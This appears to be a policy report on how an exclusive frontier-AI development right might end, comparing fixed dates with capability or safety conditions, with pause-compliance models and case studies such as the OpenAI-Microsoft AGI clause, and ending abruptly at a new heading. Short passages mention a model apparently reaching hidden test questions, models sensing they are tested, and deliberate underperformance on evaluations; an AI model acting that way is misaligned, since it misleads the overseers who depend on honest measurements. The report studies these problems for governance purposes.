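Argentina's government was caught manipulating an index that determined how much it owed. After defaulting in 2001, it issued bonds whose value rose with consumer prices. In January 2007 it replaced officials who compiled the price index at INDEC, the national statistics office. Each point by which the index understated inflation reduced what the government owed on the bonds.

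The economist Alberto Cavallo collected supermarket prices online between October 2007 and March 2011. In *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), he found that Argentine prices had risen by about 20 percent a year, while the official figure was about 8 percent. The same method gave results close to the official ones in Brazil, Chile and Colombia, so the method was probably not at fault. After three years at the Argentine rates, prices would have risen by 73 percent, but the value of a bond indexed to the official figure would have risen by only 26 percent. The holder would have lost about 27 percent of the bond's purchasing power.

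In 2011 Argentina's government fined private economists who published inflation estimates higher than the official figures. Opposition members of Congress, who had legal immunity, then began publishing an average of the private estimates. In February 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data, the first time it had censured a member. It lifted the censure in late 2016, after a new government had rebuilt the price index.

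Argentina had also sold securities that paid out in years when economic growth passed a set level. It changed the base year for its calculations and reported that growth in 2013 had fallen just short. The best-known court award came in April 2023, when the High Court in London ruled for a group of investors and ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2024.

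An excluded country would be in a weaker position than these investors. Cavallo could check the official figures because shop prices are public, but nobody outside an exclusive project could see its best models. The London ruling also came almost ten years after the year in dispute. A court can reasonably remedy an unpaid bond by awarding money with interest, but it could not give a country back ten years in which it had no part in developing AI.

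### Independent measurers

The obvious remedy is to have someone outside the project do the measuring. Anthropic has voluntarily gone some way towards this. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access, and that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six evaluators may publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require them to leave out some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

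A treaty would have to turn these courtesies into rights. Inspectors would need access that the project could not withdraw and a budget it did not control. If the project withheld evidence from the public, a few inspectors from excluded states could still examine it in a secure room and report whether it supported the published conclusion.

Some doubt would remain even with better access. In the November assessment, much of the evidence that Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. Independent inspectors may not be able to establish which interpretation is right, though they can stop a project from choosing the one that suits it.

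### Hidden tests

The project cannot train on questions it has never seen. Inspectors can also compare its scores on hidden and public questions of equal difficulty, and much higher scores on the public ones suggest memorisation. The questions would have to stay hidden even during the test, which GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour shows is not easy. Inspectors should therefore run the test on computers they control and retire each set of questions after use.

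Secrecy makes the results harder for others to check. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes. Inspectors could publish each set of questions after retiring it, so critics could at least look for flawed questions.

Keeping test questions secret does little to prevent deliberate underperformance. A model can suspect it is being tested without having seen the questions beforehand, and a project that wants a low score doesn't need to know them to get one.

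### Several indicators

A party that wants to move the trigger has more work to do if it must bend several measurements. Suppose a treaty uses three indicators. When AI has reached the milestone, the project can suppress each of them with a 30 percent chance of success. When it has not, excluded companies can set off each one falsely with a 10 percent chance. If the chances are independent, the results are:

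| Rule | Project suppresses a true trigger | Outsiders cause a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 2.7% | 27% |
| Two of the three | 22% | 2.8% |
| All three | 66% | 0.1% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a review and an automatic opening of the field can have different rules. Any one of the three indicators is enough to start a review, but requiring two would be safer for opening the field automatically.

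The calculation fails if one action affects all three indicators. A project that develops slowly holds back its compute total, its benchmark scores and the panel's opinion together. Adding a fourth indicator that also depends on the project's pace would not help. A date is the only common trigger that does not depend on that pace.

### Measurement by the party that would lose

Inspectors with no stake in the result may not look very hard. Finke describes a safety test in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

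Those who would suffer from missing the evidence should therefore be the ones to look for it. For a capability trigger, those are the excluded states and companies, which lose if the project conceals what its models can do. They would try hard to get the best performance out of a model, and they could not easily fake a success, because neutral inspectors could repeat it and check for cheating. For a safety condition, the governments that most fear opening the field would look for flaws, and they would also have to show each one to someone else.

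The founders would worry about giving rivals' experts access to their best models. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an online connection, without holding its weights, so the experts could do much of their testing from a terminal inside the project's building. They might still learn something about how the model works from its raw reasoning. If the founders find that risk unacceptable, they could let the excluded states nominate testers from neutral countries, though those testers would probably try less hard.

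### A default for missing data

A project that expects a bad result might prefer not to deliver it, so the treaty needs a rule for late, incomplete or withheld measurements. It could use the default from Anthropic's 2024 policy and count a capability milestone as reached unless the project proves otherwise by a set date. Withholding evidence would then shorten the monopoly. Having this default start a review would be safer than having it open the field immediately, since a cyberattack or an honest dispute could also delay the data.

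A safety condition is harder to protect in this way. If missing data count as a failed test, the project can extend its exclusive right by losing the records. If they count as a pass, governments may let everyone build dangerous systems because the project withheld its data. A better penalty would fall on the project alone. It could lose its share of the profits and its permission to start larger training runs until it delivered the data, while the limits on outsiders stayed in place.

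## How long rivals can keep to the term

Even if everyone trusts the measurements, an exclusive right will end early if the states enforcing it give up or a cheater overtakes them. Cheating may also get easier, because chips keep improving while the restrictions are in force.

### Less time to respond

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause agreed between two countries, one six months behind the other. The leader has just reached AI that automates coding, which is also where Gan's model of a single developer begins. The follower is not quite there yet. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research and keep adding chips. Either could secretly resume capability work.

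If the leader stands still, the follower needs more than six months to catch up. Part of its progress comes from its own research and part from the leader's methods, which spread to it through what Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, it catches up after

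T = ln(1 + u) / δ months,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the start. In the full model, research also speeds up. Gan chooses the numbers so that diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress and catching up takes 12 months.

If the follower complies for a year and then cheats, the gap is the same as before, but compute has doubled twice, which in the model doubles the speed of the follower's own research. It now needs only 8.6 months to catch up. Inspectors who discovered the programme after ten months would meet the one-year standard for detection that had seemed adequate at signing, but the follower would already be ahead.

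Gan then works out when both countries would still choose to cooperate:

1. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances alone gets 3.2 if its rival fails to respond in time, and the rival gets 0.6.
2. Inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m per month. If they do so within the response window of w months, the rival restarts and the cheater gets 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive when m is at least ln(2.2 / 1.5) / w, or 0.383 / w.
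3. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing. Neither will therefore accept an m above 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556.
4. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months. This is the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Discoveries per month needed to deter it | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
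|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Catch-up time falls below the critical window at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth. Even before then, deterrence is weak. At the minimum level of monitoring, a cheater has a 68 percent chance of success. Cutting that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than the countries would pay for even on the first day.

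### What moves the date

| Change to the basic example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| A secret programme by the leader also speeds up as compute grows | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research | Never |
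| Both countries do the same safety research, under inspection | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Shared safety research makes cooperation safer and cheating less tempting, which cuts the critical window to 5.44 months. With cheaper monitoring, Gan's 36-month pause still holds at month 31.8, when the follower no longer has time to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule.

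By the same reasoning, a pause of up to about 26 months could last to its end in the basic example. At month 18.9, a cheater would need another 6.9 months, and the pause would be over by then. However, Gan does not model the period after month 18.9 in detail.

The 18.9-month figure is not a forecast, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and took the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments. He also assumes that a country loses its strategic position once its rival overtakes it. If the advantage instead goes to whoever reaches top-expert AI first, a cheating follower would still lose in his example, because the leader would restart after 36 months and reach that level first.

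The dates change a lot when Gan replaces his chosen risks with those from his simulations. If full-speed development carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before that, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond, which means its threat to restart is not credible. If the risk is 25 percent, the rivals gain less from cooperating, and the agreement lasts only a few days.

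Slower AI progress barely extends the time rivals can keep to the term unless they share safety research. When Gan doubles the full-speed development time from 18 to 36 months, the last supportable month moves only from 18.9 to 19.1. With shared safety research, it moves from 25.5 to 31.7, where the model's range ends, or to 27.8 if the planned pause also doubles in length. But the pause achieves less when progress is slower. After three years of compliance, the risk of catastrophe is 10.3 percent, compared with 2.3 percent in the faster case, mostly because the follower does less safety research.

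### One project and many outsiders

Both of Gan's countries stop, but an exclusive project would continue while outsiders stopped, which would make the project much harder to overtake. In the model, a leader keeps its lead if its research moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which runs at about 13 percent of the leader's full speed. The leader needs only 0.86 percent of its compute to do this. If it uses 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

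A project could also keep its methods secret and restrict outsiders' access to chips. Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months.

A follower can still cause a catastrophe even if the leader stays ahead. Gan simulates a leader that slows down as much as it can without losing its lead, while the follower develops at full speed. In this simulation, the risk of catastrophe is 67 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the follower. A slow, careful monopoly therefore protects people only as long as the limits on outsiders work.

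Outsiders also have less reason to comply than Gan's follower, which keeps half the control over AI if it cooperates. Suppose a country would have half the control in an open race but only a quarter under an exclusive right. With Gan's other numbers, its payoff from complying falls from 2.5 to 1.6. If the project then paused for safety, the critical window would increase from 6.89 months to 58, which is more time than the project would ever have.

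Shared profits worth 0.9 on the same scale would restore the original window, provided that a cheater lost them. Sharing benefits, as MacAskill proposes, therefore helps keep outsiders from cheating as well as compensating them. The project could also pay for the monitoring. Several short pauses would be safer than one long one, which fits MacAskill's wish to slow down for a few months at a time.

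### Plan A and Plan S

The pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would last five years, about three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's basic example. It would begin only after AI had matched top human experts. The project also considered a full shutdown, Plan S, in which governments would stop making AI more capable at the outset and resume only after several years, if at all.

Plan A rejects the halt mainly on the grounds that even a well-run one would plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within a decade or so. In a comment on Zvi's introduction to the plan, one Plan A author gave the plan's own deal about a 50 percent chance of dissolving or badly weakening by 2040, and a secret project only about a 10 percent chance of reaching top-expert AI undetected by then. The commenter therefore seems to think the deal is much more likely to fail openly than to be defeated by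 a successful cheater.

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, puts the risk that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens within the first five years at 35 to 40 percent. Combined with the 50 percent figure, this implies that a deal that survived five years would have about an 80 percent chance of surviving the next five.

If a deal fails after three years, Plan A will at least have produced three years of research by increasingly capable AI. A halt would have given as much time but much less help from AI. Astral Codex Ten adds that the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics accumulate during a delay, and that AI might reduce those risks.

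Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that the extra research would be worth much. In remarks quoted by Zvi, he says people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. But he thinks trying Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a halt.

Supporters of a halt also argue that a simple rule against training new AI is easier to keep. Under Plan A, governments would have to judge repeatedly which systems were safe enough, and each judgment could start a dispute. A critic of the AI Futures Project complains that its proposed deal has no decision procedures, although it describes in detail how the two governments would watch and destroy each other's computers. Lifland agrees that a halt is simpler at first, but guesses that it would be less stable, because better AI could help develop technology to maintain the deal.

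Another way to make a halt last is to dismantle chip production, as commenters on Plan A proposed. Some would also destroy many existing chips and split up the industry's expert teams. A new chip factory is much easier to detect than a new algorithm. Dismantling production would also keep catch-up time from falling in Gan's model, where it falls only because compute grows.

Algorithms would keep improving, though. One of Plan A's authors imagines negotiations on how to restart AI dragging on for years, while a hidden project makes its methods 10 or 100 times more efficient and comes close to automating AI research. Dismantling chip production would therefore only delay a race, and it would make any hidden stock of chips more valuable by leaving fewer in the world.

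### Chips that a broken deal would release

Plan A does the opposite, slowing the improvement of algorithms while letting compute grow, partly because large models that reason in readable text may be easier to control than small ones that do not. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the new data centres to dry wood piled up near a fire.

He calculates that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an explosion in AI capability about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster than without the deal, and a process that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster, and the same process would take less than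 a day.

A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that research also needs time. If an experiment takes a week, adding chips will not produce its result any sooner. This is a good objection, and the 600-fold figure is probably much too high. But even a fivefold increase would still be a problem, because it would reduce a year to about ten weeks.

Dangerous algorithms would build up along with chips. Under Plan A, companies would publish new algorithms and the governments would ban the dangerous ones, so a cheater could use all the banned algorithms at once. More companies and countries would also acquire enough compute to start their own intelligence explosion.

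Plan A proposes putting American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could easily destroy them. Davidson doubts that either side would detect cheating and act on it within days, but he worries more that they would choose not to act. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking, but here it could stop a country from enforcing the deal. If China destroyed American data centres, it would expect to lose its own. It would also have to destroy factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, and the United States would do the same to China's. Both would lose most of their physical economy, and China's compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth.

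Davidson would start by freezing the number of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. If that proved unsafe, governments could add chips later. If they had started with Plan A instead, they would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres. He admits that algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and he is not sure which approach is safer.

An exclusive right would reduce the number of organisations able to start an intelligence explosion, but it would concentrate the most powerful chips in one project. If the members of MacAskill's project fell out, the American government could seize the data centres on its territory, and perhaps the models in them. The partners would have kill switches, but they would face the problem Davidson describes, of having to use them within days and doing themselves great harm in the process.

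### When the agreement fails before safety arrives

The earlier illustration of a fixed term assumed that the agreement would last. Suppose instead that it has a constant yearly chance of collapse, so that half of such agreements fail within ten years. Plan A expects roughly this failure rate for its own agreement. A collapse immediately opens development to rivals. As before, the time until open development becomes safe has a median of 10 years and a log standard deviation of 1.

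| Planned end of the right | Chance of opening the field while it is unsafe, if the agreement always lasts | The same chance, if half of agreements collapse within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 years | 76% | 80% |
| After 15 years | 34% | 58% |
| After 36 years | 10% | 53% |
| When open development is safe, with a perfect test | 0% | 52% |

Extending the term from 15 to 36 years cuts the risk by 24 percentage points if the agreement is sure to last, but by only 5 points if it may collapse. Even a perfect safety condition fails about half the time, because the agreement often ends before the condition is met.

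In this illustration, either making safety arrive twice as fast or halving the yearly chance of collapse would cut the 52 percent to 35 percent. Plan A aims to do the first with better AI, and supporters of a halt hope a simpler rule will do the second. Neither side has much evidence, since nobody has tried either kind of deal.

A fixed date has an advantage over an open-ended term because, as the date approaches, a secret programme has less time to overtake the others before they resume openly. Renewing the term removes this advantage, and it does not reset the catch-up time in Gan's model. If his two countries renewed a 24-month pause, the second term would begin with a catch-up time of 5.74 months, already below the critical window. Each extension would need cheaper monitoring, faster responses or tighter limits on chips.

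Compute and capability milestones make the problem worse. If the project pauses, the exclusive right lasts longer, while outsiders gain chips and need less time to catch up.

Under a safety condition, governments may see the agreement weakening years before anyone can show that open development is safe. They could try to keep members from leaving with harsh withdrawal terms, as MIRI's draft does, but such terms work only if the remaining members are willing to enforce them. The treaty could also require inspectors to estimate regularly how long a secret programme would need to catch up. If the estimate fell below a set minimum, the parties would have to bring that time back up to the minimum, for instance by inspecting more often or freezing the supply of chips.

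If the parties could not restore it, they would have to choose between keeping the exclusive right and opening the field in stages before safety was certain. Opening early would break the safety condition, but the parties could still inspect new developers, limit the size of their training runs and share what the project had learned about safety. They probably could not do any of this if they kept the exclusive right and the arrangement collapsed.

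## What happened when parties chose between dates and conditions

No exclusive right to develop frontier AI has ever existed, so evidence about how its term might work has to come from other cases. In the past year or so, the parties to a commercial contract, European lawmakers and a company making a public promise have each had to decide whether an obligation concerning AI should depend on a date or a condition. A central bank and the parties to a post-war peace settlement faced the same choice earlier.

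These five cases are illustrations and cannot show how often dates or conditions fail, because agreements that the parties publicly changed are easier to find than agreements that quietly ended as written.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and the AGI clause

The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft is the closest of the five to this report's subject, because it made AGI the end point of an exclusive right. The software developer Willison (2026) traces its wording from the start in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end.

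The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars. The contract dealt with this by letting OpenAI alone decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* says the decision belonged to OpenAI's board. OpenAI therefore controlled the announcement that would free it from Microsoft's claims, much as Argentina's government controlled the price index that determined how much it owed. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

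In December 2024 the news site The Information reported a very different definition, which Willison quotes from a summary. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion, the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The report relied on documents OpenAI had given to investors, and neither company has published the definition.

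If the report is right, the definition protected Microsoft well, because its rights could not end until OpenAI's systems could earn Microsoft its full return. Profits are also easier to check than general intelligence. But profit is a poor measure of what AI can do. A company could earn $100 billion from a mediocre system with a billion subscribers, or build a superhuman one and keep it in the laboratory. The reported wording also concerned the ability to generate profits rather than profits already earned, so the parties might have had to argue over a forecast.

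In October 2025 the companies kept AGI in the contract but reduced how much depended on it. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The new terms also extended some of Microsoft's rights to fixed dates. Six months later the companies changed the terms again:

| Right | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
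| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | Ended immediately |
| Exclusive sale of access to OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | Until AGI | Ended immediately |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI, though spread over a longer period than before | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

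Under the October terms, the licence would end on a fixed date, rights to the research methods would end at a date or a milestone, whichever came first, and exclusivity would end only at a milestone. If the panel had never verified AGI, Microsoft's exclusive rights could have lasted indefinitely. Microsoft also received about 27 percent of the restructured company, worth roughly $135 billion, so it would have shared in the gains from AGI even after losing its other rights.

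The expert panel could only confirm or reject a declaration of AGI that OpenAI had already made. This was enough to stop OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights too early, which was what Microsoft feared. It would not stop a project from extending its exclusive right by never declaring the milestone, so a panel for such a project would need the power to open an inquiry itself. The companies' announcement left out how they would choose the experts.

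Another term restricted Microsoft's own research. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared AGI, its models had to stay within compute thresholds well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time. The thresholds applied only before a declaration, so this limit would apparently have ended when AGI arrived, the same awkward timing as in a treaty that opens the field at AGI.

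On 27 February 2026, as OpenAI announced new investors and partners, Microsoft published a joint statement saying that nothing in the relationship had changed. Willison quotes a line from it confirming that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding when OpenAI had reached it had not changed. Exactly two months later, the companies announced the April terms.

### Why the companies dropped the clause

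The companies gave general reasons for the new agreement. OpenAI (2026) says that the pace of innovation required the partnership to evolve, and that the agreement simplifies the partnership and offers "flexibility, certainty" and greater predictability. OpenAI does not criticize the definition of AGI or the expert panel in the announcement. It says its payments through 2030 are "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. The Verge, a technology news site, reached the same conclusion.

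The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which relies on The Information, gives a more specific reason. OpenAI reportedly wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft thought this might breach their contract. The two chief executives reportedly negotiated the changes themselves within weeks. The companies may well have dropped the AGI condition partly because nobody could measure AGI, since a clause that nobody can apply does little for predictability, but neither company has said so.

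The terms look like a trade. OpenAI could now use any cloud provider. Microsoft gave up exclusivity and accepted a cap on OpenAI's payments to it, but a declaration of AGI could no longer end those payments early. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share, which The Decoder puts at 20 percent, of its sales of OpenAI's models.

Microsoft's exclusivity ended through a bargain with OpenAI, before its AGI milestone and without a fixed end date. Neither early expiry nor overrun occurred in the sense that matters for a treaty, because nobody declared AGI and nobody's safety depended on when the rights ended. OpenAI might have waited much longer without something to offer in return. Countries excluded from a frontier AI project might have far less to offer, so they could not rely on negotiating their way out of a badly drafted term.

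Microsoft's deal with OpenAI differs from an exclusive AI project in other ways too. Microsoft had exclusive rights to one company's technology, while Google, Anthropic and others remained free to build their own. OpenAI controlled the measurement and wanted Microsoft's rights to end. An exclusive project would also control the measurement, but it would want its own right to continue. Two companies will also find it easier to rewrite a contract than a dozen governments will to rewrite a treaty, partly because the companies can settle their differences with money.

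### The EU's rules for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in hiring, education, border control and access to essential services. Their makers must meet requirements for data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness. The law originally required these duties to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into certain regulated products.

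By late 2025 the preparations were behind schedule. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the Act, listed delays in appointing national authorities and the bodies that would check compliance. There was also a shortage of harmonised standards, the technical specifications companies can follow to show they are obeying the law. The Commission feared that starting on time would raise costs for businesses and public authorities and slow innovation.

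It proposed to make the start depend on the missing standards, or on other tools that would do the same job. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, sets out how this would have worked. The Commission would decide when adequate support was available. The duties would then begin six months later for stand-alone systems and twelve months later for AI in regulated products, with a latest date for each. If S is the day of the Commission's decision, the duties would begin at

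min(S + 6 months, 2 December 2027) for stand-alone systems, and
min(S + 12 months, 2 August 2028) for AI in regulated products.

If the Commission had made its decision on 1 January 2027, the duties would have started on 1 July 2027 and 1 January 2028, five and seven months before the latest dates. For stand-alone systems, a decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference.

This is an earlier-of clause for the start of an obligation. It would have protected the public as soon as companies could reasonably comply, and its latest dates would have kept slow work on standards from postponing the duties forever. But CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* objected that businesses would not know when to be ready, because the Commission could trigger the duties earlier than they expected.

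The European Parliament and the EU's member governments, which had to approve the change, removed the condition and kept the dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, requires stand-alone high-risk systems to comply from 2 December 2027 and those in regulated products from 2 August 2028, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Commission had proposed these same dates as backstops. The public must therefore wait until the latest dates the original proposal allowed, even if the standards are ready a year earlier.

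A Parliament spokesperson told the law firm Pinsent Masons that the legislators hoped fixed dates would increase clarity and predictability. The Council, which represents the governments, stressed urgency in a statement published as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, since the old start date was only weeks away. Parliament had approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), explains that the postponement is meant to allow the necessary standards and support to be put in place. The legislators therefore shared the Commission's concern, but they set dates based on a guess about when the standards would be ready instead of leaving the start to a later decision that they were.

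By the EU's own account, the August 2026 date was a mistake, because it came before companies had the means to comply. Legislators took nearly eight months from the Commission's proposal to correct it, and finished only 25 days before the duties were due to begin. Nobody can tell yet whether the new dates are better. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, legislators will have to either let the duties start without them or postpone the duties again.

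Under the rejected proposal, the Commission would have judged whether the standards and guidance were adequate, even though it was preparing much of the guidance itself. The standards come from European standards bodies, whose committees include experts from companies that must obey the rules. Those companies might have gained from working slowly, though the proposal's final deadlines would have limited how much.

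The case is only a limited guide to ending an exclusive right, because it concerned when restrictions would start. Delay helped the companies facing those restrictions, whereas delay in ending an exclusive right would hurt the companies it restricts. A majority in one legislature can also correct a date more easily than rival states can. The dependence on unfinished technical work does carry over. If drafters set a treaty's expiry date hoping that safety tests will exist by then, governments may reach the date without the tests, as the EU nearly did.

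### The Bank of England's unemployment threshold

A promise by the Bank of England is a cleaner test of a numerical milestone, because an independent body measured the number and nobody seriously accused anyone of manipulating it. In August 2013 the Bank promised not to raise its main interest rate from 0.5 percent at least until unemployment fell to 7 percent. Britain was recovering slowly from the financial crisis, and the Bank wanted households and companies to borrow and spend without fearing an early rate rise. It chose a condition over a date so that the promise would adjust to the speed of the recovery.

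Unemployment stood at 7.8 percent, and the Bank's forecasts implied that it would take about three years to reach the threshold. It took about eight months. The Office for National Statistics reported 7.1 percent in January 2014 and 6.9 percent in April.

Faster growth was only part of the reason. Employers hired more people than the Bank had expected for the amount the economy was producing, and output per worker remained weak. The Bank had chosen unemployment as a sign of the economy's spare capacity, but unemployment changed much faster than spare capacity did. A treaty that took high FrontierMath scores as a sign of AGI could have failed in the same way.

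The early arrival did little direct harm because the Bank had called 7 percent a threshold and not a trigger. Reaching it would lead the rate-setting committee to consider a rise but would not require one. In February 2014, before unemployment had officially reached 7 percent, the committee replaced the single number with a broader judgment about spare capacity. It did not raise rates until November 2017, and that rise only reversed a cut made the year before. An automatic rule would have raised rates in the spring of 2014, more than three years before the committee chose to raise them.

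The promise also had escape clauses. It would lapse if the committee thought inflation was likely to be 2.5 percent or higher in 18 to 24 months, if people stopped expecting inflation to stay under control, or if low rates threatened financial stability in a way that regulators could not otherwise contain. An exclusive right with a capability trigger could have similar clauses. For example, it might end at a stated level of AI ability unless inspectors had found that safeguards against biological weapons were failing. But the Bank's own committees judged whether the escape clauses applied, and an exclusive project that could judge its own clauses could easily extend its monopoly.

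The trigger came too early because the forecast was wrong and the indicator had stopped tracking what the Bank cared about. Independent measurement did not prevent either problem. The Bank also had decades of unemployment data, while AI forecasters have only a few years of benchmark scores.

The Bank lost some credibility, and in June 2014 a member of Parliament compared it to an "unreliable boyfriend" for its changing signals on interest rates. But it could abandon its numerical threshold after six months without anyone's permission. It could also reverse a mistaken rate change a month later, whereas a developer cannot take back dangerous model weights after publishing them. Apart from the use of an indicator, the case has little in common with an exclusive right to develop frontier AI. It supports using a capability milestone to start a review, but not to end the exclusive right.

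### The High Representative in Bosnia

In Bosnia and Herzegovina, foreign governments gave up an end date because they thought the country was not ready. The peace agreement that ended the war of 1992 to 1995 created an international High Representative to oversee the agreement's civilian side. Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026) explains that the High Representative can impose laws and remove public officials. The Peace Implementation Council, a group of countries and international organisations, chooses the High Representative through its Steering Board.

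In June 2006 the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council planned to close the Office of the High Representative in Bosnia on 30 June 2007. In February 2007 it postponed the closure by a year, and in February 2008 it replaced the date with five objectives and two conditions. The objectives required Bosnia's politicians to divide state property between the levels of government, settle the ownership of military property, finish carrying out an international ruling on the disputed district of Brčko, put public finances on a sustainable basis and strengthen the rule of law. The conditions were an agreement with the EU, which Bosnia signed in June 2008, and a positive assessment of the country by the Steering Board itself.

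The last condition gives the Board almost complete discretion. Even if Bosnia achieved everything else, the office would stay open until the Board was satisfied that the country respected the peace agreement. A treaty that ended an exclusive right when its members considered open development safe would have the same weakness. The five objectives are more specific, but "rule of law" is a matter of degree, with no clear day on which a country achieves it.

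The objectives also leave part of the decision to politicians with opposing interests. Leaders of Republika Srpska, the part of Bosnia with a Serb majority, resent the office's powers and want it to close, but a settlement on state property may require them to give up land and buildings they claim. Politicians who see the office as protection against the country's break-up have less reason to hurry. The same could happen with an exclusive right if the treaty required the project and its critics to agree on safety standards before the right ended.

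Nineteen years after its planned closure, the office was still open and had no deadline for closing. The German politician Christian Schmidt, who had held it since 2021, announced his resignation in May 2026, and the Steering Board failed to agree on a successor at a two-day meeting in June. On 30 June it chose his American deputy, Louis Crishock, as a temporary replacement. *Schmidt odlazi, Amerikanac od 1. srpnja privremeno na čelu OHR-a* (Mavrak, 2026) reported that this arrangement would last until 14 July at the latest, by which time the Board expected to have appointed a permanent successor. Crishock took over on 1 July (Radio Slobodna Evropa, *Vršitelj dužnosti visokog predstavnika u BiH Louis Crishock preuzeo dužnost od Schmidta*).

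The resignation also reopened the question of whether the office should exist. In *Bosnien bald ohne Schiedsrichter?*, Ferstl (2026) reports that the office's critics include Wolfgang Petritsch, an Austrian diplomat who once held the post, and that American pressure is said to have led to Schmidt's departure. Xinhua reported that the Board's members were still negotiating the international community's future role in the country. If the office closes soon, it may well be because its most powerful backers have changed their minds. In that case, the 2008 conditions would have kept the office open for years without determining when it closed.

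This is a very long overrun of the original plan. It is much harder to establish that it is an overrun in the sense used for an exclusive right, because the country would have to have been stable without the office. The office's defenders can argue that closing it in 2007 would have endangered the peace, and its critics can answer that Bosnian politicians will never learn to compromise while a foreigner can impose the result. The same argument could arise over a frontier AI monopoly, because nobody could observe what would have happened if the field had opened sooner.

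The arrangement in Bosnia is uncomfortably similar to an exclusive AI project. A group of mostly foreign governments holds power over people who did not elect it, and the same governments judge when they no longer need that power. Unlike the UN's restrictions on Iran, the arrangement has no final date. But the governments have less incentive to prolong it than they would with an AI project, because the High Representative costs them money. The office also has not become harder to remove with time. An open-ended condition would therefore be riskier for an exclusive project than it was in Bosnia.

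### Anthropic's delay

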